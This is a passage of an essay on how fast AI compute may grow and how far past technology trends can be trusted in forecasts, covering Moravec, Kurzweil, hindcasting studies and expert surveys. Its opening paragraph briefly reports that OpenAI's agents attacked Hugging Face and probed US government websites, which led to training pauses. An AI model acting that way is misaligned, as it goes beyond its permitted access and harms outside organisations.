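OpenAI paused training more than once in 2026. Its *Path to Astra* describes a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning in August, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It also describes a hold on the company's largest planned run until 28 August. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. These decisions show that a leading company will interrupt expensive work for safety reasons, but they had little effect on long-term growth, since compute that grows fivefold a year grows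 by only about 6% in two weeks. Builders also keep working on data centres during a pause, so a company can resume with a larger run than the one it stopped.

A lasting agreement would matter much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators. Pachocki has suggested limits based partly on loss. If developers agreed to at most double training compute each year, the 400-fold increase from Grok 4 would take 8.6 years instead of 3.7.

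Such an agreement is hard to reach because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors. A few days earlier, President Trump had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Fitzgerald predicts a trillion dollars of spending in 2027 unless there is serious "pacing", but investors have little reason so far to plan for pacing.

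### Fast growth, then slower growth

These limits suggest that growth will have two phases. In the first, companies keep raising their budgets, building larger sites and taking a larger share of the world's chips. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, effective compute keeps growing 15-fold a year.

The first phase could end as early as 2028 if spending stops growing after 2027, as the analysts in Vanguard's chart expect. Epoch AI thinks developers could sustain fivefold growth in training compute for a year or two after growth in their total compute begins to slow, by giving a larger share of it to training. If there is enough money and power, the first phase could last until about 2030. It is unlikely to last much longer, because by the early 2030s the trends in spending, site power and chip production would all require an implausible share of the world's money, electricity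 or factories.

In the second phase, budgets grow more like the rest of the economy, and most of the growth comes from better chips and algorithms. Take 5% annual growth in spending and a doubling of computing power per dollar every two years. Compute then grows by

$$1.05 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 1.5 \text{ times a year}$$

The total depends mostly on what happens to algorithmic efficiency:

| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Annual growth in effective compute | Years for a 15-fold gain |
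|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.5 times | 1.8 |
| 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 3.4 |
| None | 1.5 times | 6.9 |

A 15-fold gain takes one year in the first phase, so the second phase is little more than half as fast even in the most favourable row. In an older report, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly expected better hardware and algorithms to allow further progress but not to fully offset slower growth in compute. The middle row seems the safest guess if algorithmic research depends on large experiments. AI that can do the research itself could push the figure well above the top row.

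Spending could also grow faster than the economy for some time. If it grew 23% a year, as fast as the large technology companies' operating cash, compute would grow 1.7-fold a year, which is still only about a third of the present rate.

In the second phase, better chips alone would double computation every two years, the pace of Moore's law. Growth could continue at roughly that rate until the late 2030s or the 2040s, when present chip technology approaches its limit in energy efficiency. After that, a company that wanted more computation would have to use more electricity, find a better algorithm or wait for a different kind of chip.

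## How far a past trend can be trusted over decades

The microprocessor's history proves that a technology can improve for half a century. But people compare AI to the microprocessor because they know how it turned out, so the example doesn't show how often technologies improve for that long.

### Technologies that improved and then stopped

The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, and solar cells found their first practical use on a satellite in 1958. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that by 2013 the price of solar modules had fallen about 2,330-fold after inflation, while nuclear electricity in the United States had become two or three times as expensive. The price of coal has moved up and down for 150 years without any clear trend. An optimist in 1960 could have compared either nuclear or solar power to a past success, but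 would have been badly wrong about nuclear power.

Airliner speeds rose quickly until the late 1950s and then levelled off. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles an hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at close to 600. If speed had kept tripling every 22 years, an airliner of 2024 would have flown at about 16,000 miles an hour. Today's airliners fly slightly slower than the 707 did. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned too much fuel and made too much noise, and airlines retired it without a replacement. Meanwhile flying became much cheaper and safer. Progress stalled only in speed, the measure people had been watching, much as processors kept improving in other ways after their clock speeds stopped rising.

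Calling AI a general-purpose technology doesn't avoid the selection problem. *Technology Review*, a magazine owned by MIT, has regularly picked technologies it expects to be breakthroughs, and *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* concludes that the magazine's forecasts were poor. The same study notes that economists count chips among the general-purpose technologies partly because chips improved rapidly for decades. Putting AI in that category because it has many uses therefore doesn't justify inferring that it will improve for as long as chips did.

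### Brooks and the Moon

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (Brooks, 2020), the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, compares AI to early flight. He likens twentieth-century AI research to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) to the first engine light enough for powered flight. Brooks expects AI to transform the economy, as aircraft did, and to keep improving for decades. He also expects something else to replace deep learning eventually, since no modern aircraft engine works like those of 1903.

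His analogy puts human-level intelligence on the Moon. Improving aeroplanes will never get anyone there, because the trip takes a rocket, which works on different principles. In the analogy, nobody knows how strong gravity is either. On a planet twice as wide as the Earth and equally dense, gravity would be twice as strong, and chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit.

Brooks agrees with nearly everything the microprocessor analogy implies about AI, except where AI will end up. Someone could accept that AI is crude, useful and decades from maturity, and still not expect it to match people. His own analogy and the microprocessor one fit the present equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence. Brooks acknowledges that he "started with the beliefs" and found his analogy afterwards.

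A reader of Brooks's essay objected that there is only empty space between the Earth and the Moon, whereas many useful partial abilities lie between present AI and human-level AI. This objection is stronger now, because models have acquired many of those abilities since 2020. Brooks also gives no way to tell a better aeroplane from a rocket, so it's unclear which of the two a reasoning model is. Even if AI does need a rocket, the wait may not be very long. The first liquid-fuelled rocket flew in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight, and people landed on the Moon 43 years after that.

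### What old price records show

Hand-picked examples can support almost any forecast, so it is better to test a rule on many technologies. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tests six formulas on the costs and production volumes of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. It fits each formula to the data up to some past year and compares the forecasts with what happened next, a method called hindcasting. Wright's law, in which cost depends on cumulative production, did best. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, came close behind. One of the more complicated formulas fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it.

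Forecast errors grew with the number of years ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The expected error grew from a factor of two at 11 years to about a factor of five at 21.

The two leading formulas performed alike because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, so time and production rose together. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), confirmed that when one formula missed, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. The records are a limited guide to AI because its inputs will probably grow much more slowly after about 2030, and few of the 62 technologies had a comparable break in production.

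J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond turned the generalised Moore's law into a method for calculating how wrong a forecast is likely to be. They treat progress as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the average yearly change in $y_t$ (the drift) and $n_t$ is a random shock. In a random walk, a shock is permanent because the next year's change starts from the current cost, whereas a shock to an ordinary trend line doesn't affect later years.

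A forecaster with $m$ years of data estimates the drift and extends it $\tau$ years into the future. If $K$ is the typical size of a yearly shock, the variance of the error is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second comes from error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the variance is $20 + 400/8 = 70$ units with eight years of data, $20 + 400/40 = 30$ with forty years, and still 20 with unlimited data.

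In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of transistors fell by about 39% a year, with shocks of size $K = 0.24$. The table gives the factor by which a 20-year forecast is typically off for a technology with shocks of that size. The actual cost should be within that factor of the forecast about two times in three.

| Years of past data | Units of variance | Typical error | Typical error if shocks cluster |
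|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 | 7-fold | 15-fold |
| 40 | 30 | 4-fold | 6-fold |
| Unlimited | 20 | 3-fold | 4-fold |

The last column is more realistic. Farmer and Lafond found that good and bad years tended to come in runs, which roughly doubled the variance.

A 15-fold error is large, but costs falling 39% a year would drop about 22,000-fold in 20 years. Someone with only eight years of data could therefore have been confident that transistors would get far cheaper. This is the best statistical support for extending an early trend. Farmer and Lafond tested their method on 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, and errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the formula predicts. Beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, though there was much less data for those forecasts.

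The same method gives a rough idea of the uncertainty for AI. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, which gives seven years of data. Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, and if Farmer and Lafond's fitted relationship between the two holds for AI, $K$ is about 0.9. The typical error of a 20-year forecast is then more than 3,000-fold. But because the horizon doubles so quickly, this means reaching a given level about seven years early or late, or nine if shocks cluster. That is more certainty than most AI forecasters claim, and probably too much, because the calculation extends the relationship beyond the fastest technology in the data, DNA sequencing, and applies it to a measure that isn't a cost. It also assumes that whatever drove the trend will keep driving it.

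Even these tests only partly avoid the selection problem. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of data, which excludes products that failed within a few years. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because they weren't clearly improving. AI is clearly improving, so it is fair to compare it with the remaining 53. But the data on those 53 only show known products getting cheaper, while the claim about AI is that it will do things no model can do now.

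### Two forecasts that have come due

Some people extended hardware trends to human-level AI decades ago. One of the first was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A computer-vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying these gives

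$$100 \times 10^6 \times 10 \times 10^5 = 10^{14}$$

instructions per second for the whole brain. From a century of data on the price of computing, Moravec predicted that machines costing about $1,000 would reach this speed in the 2020s.

Moravec's hardware forecast was excellent. The GeForce RTX 5090, released in January 2025 at $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money, can do roughly $10^{14}$ arithmetic operations a second, although it is a graphics card rather than a complete computer and reaches that speed only on work it can divide up. Moravec was also right to dismiss the many articles of the time predicting that progress in chips would end. Engineers had published similar warnings in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres wide. But he expected components based on quantum interference to start taking over within about a decade, and they never did. He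 also didn't foresee that the gains after 2005 would come mostly from doing many operations at once.

*Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec's account of how his predicted dates moved, makes the success look less tidy. In 1974 he thought $10^{12}$ operations a second would be enough, and that an Apollo-scale effort could provide them in about ten years, but nobody funded one. By the mid-1980s he had raised the requirement to $10^{13}$ and expected a $10,000 computer to meet it by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it again to $10^{14}$ and cut the budget to $1,000, yet the date stayed at about 2030 because the price of computing had started to fall faster. If a hardware forecast assumes doubling every 18 months, a tenfold error in the target moves the date by only five years.

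The step from forecasting hardware to forecasting intelligence is not reliable. Moravec estimated roughly how much computation it takes to run a mind, but not how much it takes to create one. He correctly expected developers to train a system once on large central computers and then copy it to many smaller machines, but he suggested that the central computers might have 1,000 times the power of a robot's. A machine performing $10^{14}$ operations a second would take about 160,000 years to complete the training run for Grok 4, and 1,000 such machines would still take 160 years.

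Moravec also compared AI to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills. By 1998 it had covered arithmetic and reached chess and theorem proving. He expected it to cover the peaks, which included social interaction and hand-eye coordination, within another half century, or by about 2048. He got the order partly wrong, because models could hold a fluent conversation years before they could do research-level mathematics. Hand-eye coordination seems to be one of the last skills, as he expected, and his deadline is still more than 20 years away.

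In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil repeated his 1999 forecast of human-level AI by 2029. He expected supercomputers to match his estimate for the brain, $10^{16}$ operations a second, by about 2010 and personal computers to do so by about 2020. He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and the singularity, a profound transformation of human life by machine intelligence, in 2045.

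Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to reach $10^{16}$ operations a second around 2010 and a personal computer to do so around 2020. A Japanese supercomputer passed that speed in 2011, but personal computers are still far behind. Even the RTX 5090, released in 2025, manages about a hundredth of that speed in ordinary arithmetic, though it does better with low-precision numbers. Kurzweil also expected AI software to come largely from scanning the brain and copying how it works, whereas developers got language models by training networks on text. His dates for capable AI look much better now than they did to most people in 2005, but he was wrong about both the cheap hardware and the method, so it is hard to know how much to trust his later dates.

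### What forecasters expect now

Forecasters still give very different dates for human-level AI, partly because they answer different questions. One of the most demanding definitions comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments). Its figures below are from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published in leading AI journals and conferences, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the group's latest results. Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast.

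| Forecasters | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
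| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI (July 2026) | One system passes a conversation test, two written tests and a video game | 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general" AI (July 2026) | One system passes a two-hour conversation test, harder exams and a coding test, and assembles a model car | 2032 |

The first two dates are conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. If the panel does agree, the expert gives a 25% chance that the date is 2039 or earlier, a 50% chance that it is 2050 or earlier, and a 75% chance that it is 2065 or earlier. Without the condition, the chance by 2050 is $0.8 \times 0.5$, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

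The institute also asks what the panel will agree on, which can differ from what will be true. Someone who expects 20% of a panel to choose a scenario isn't necessarily giving that scenario a 20% chance. The institute revised its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out an error in how it had treated a question of this kind.

Wording matters even more in the AI Impacts survey, where a question about tasks and a question about occupations produced answers 56 years apart. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. The researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the gap. They invited nearly 20,000 people in December 2024 and analysed 1,580 responses. They think the sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

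A median forecast also hides a lot of disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts were still far more cautious than the warnings of AI company leaders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, treats a slowdown or plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible by 2030.

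In a small survey from October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. 52% thought that AI would need a fundamental breakthrough to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, but 66% thought that such AI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18% must have given both answers, so they apparently agree with Brooks that AI needs a breakthrough, but think it has already happened or will within five years.

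### Who has guessed too low

Experts, superforecasters and the public have all underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the institute's survey closed. As a reader noted in a comment on the article, that score was only 5 problems out of 15, and earlier models had between them already solved three.

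The same pattern had appeared in a four-month tournament the institute ran in 2022. Hadshar describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Both groups underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

AI progress again outpaced forecasts in spring 2026. The institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, on METR's measure, by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours at the time. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Murphy and colleagues' experts had also given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Navier–Stokes is one of these problems,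 so if OpenAI's proof holds up, this happened within about a year of the forecast.

These misses are a good reason to raise short-term forecasts of test scores, but a weaker reason to expect human-level AI sooner, because models do much worse at messy work than at tests. Some forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. The *AI 2027* scenario had AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, but by the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project had moved its estimate for fully automated coding to the early 2030s.

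Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts have moved their forecast date for machines that do every task better than humans earlier each time, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If they were using all the available evidence, their next revision would be as likely to go up as down, so three falls in a row suggest that they react too slowly, though three is a small number. A naive correction would be to extend the trend. If the forecast date kept falling by five years annually, as it did in the latest survey, it would match the current date at the end of 2027. At the average pace since 2016, it would do so in 2030.
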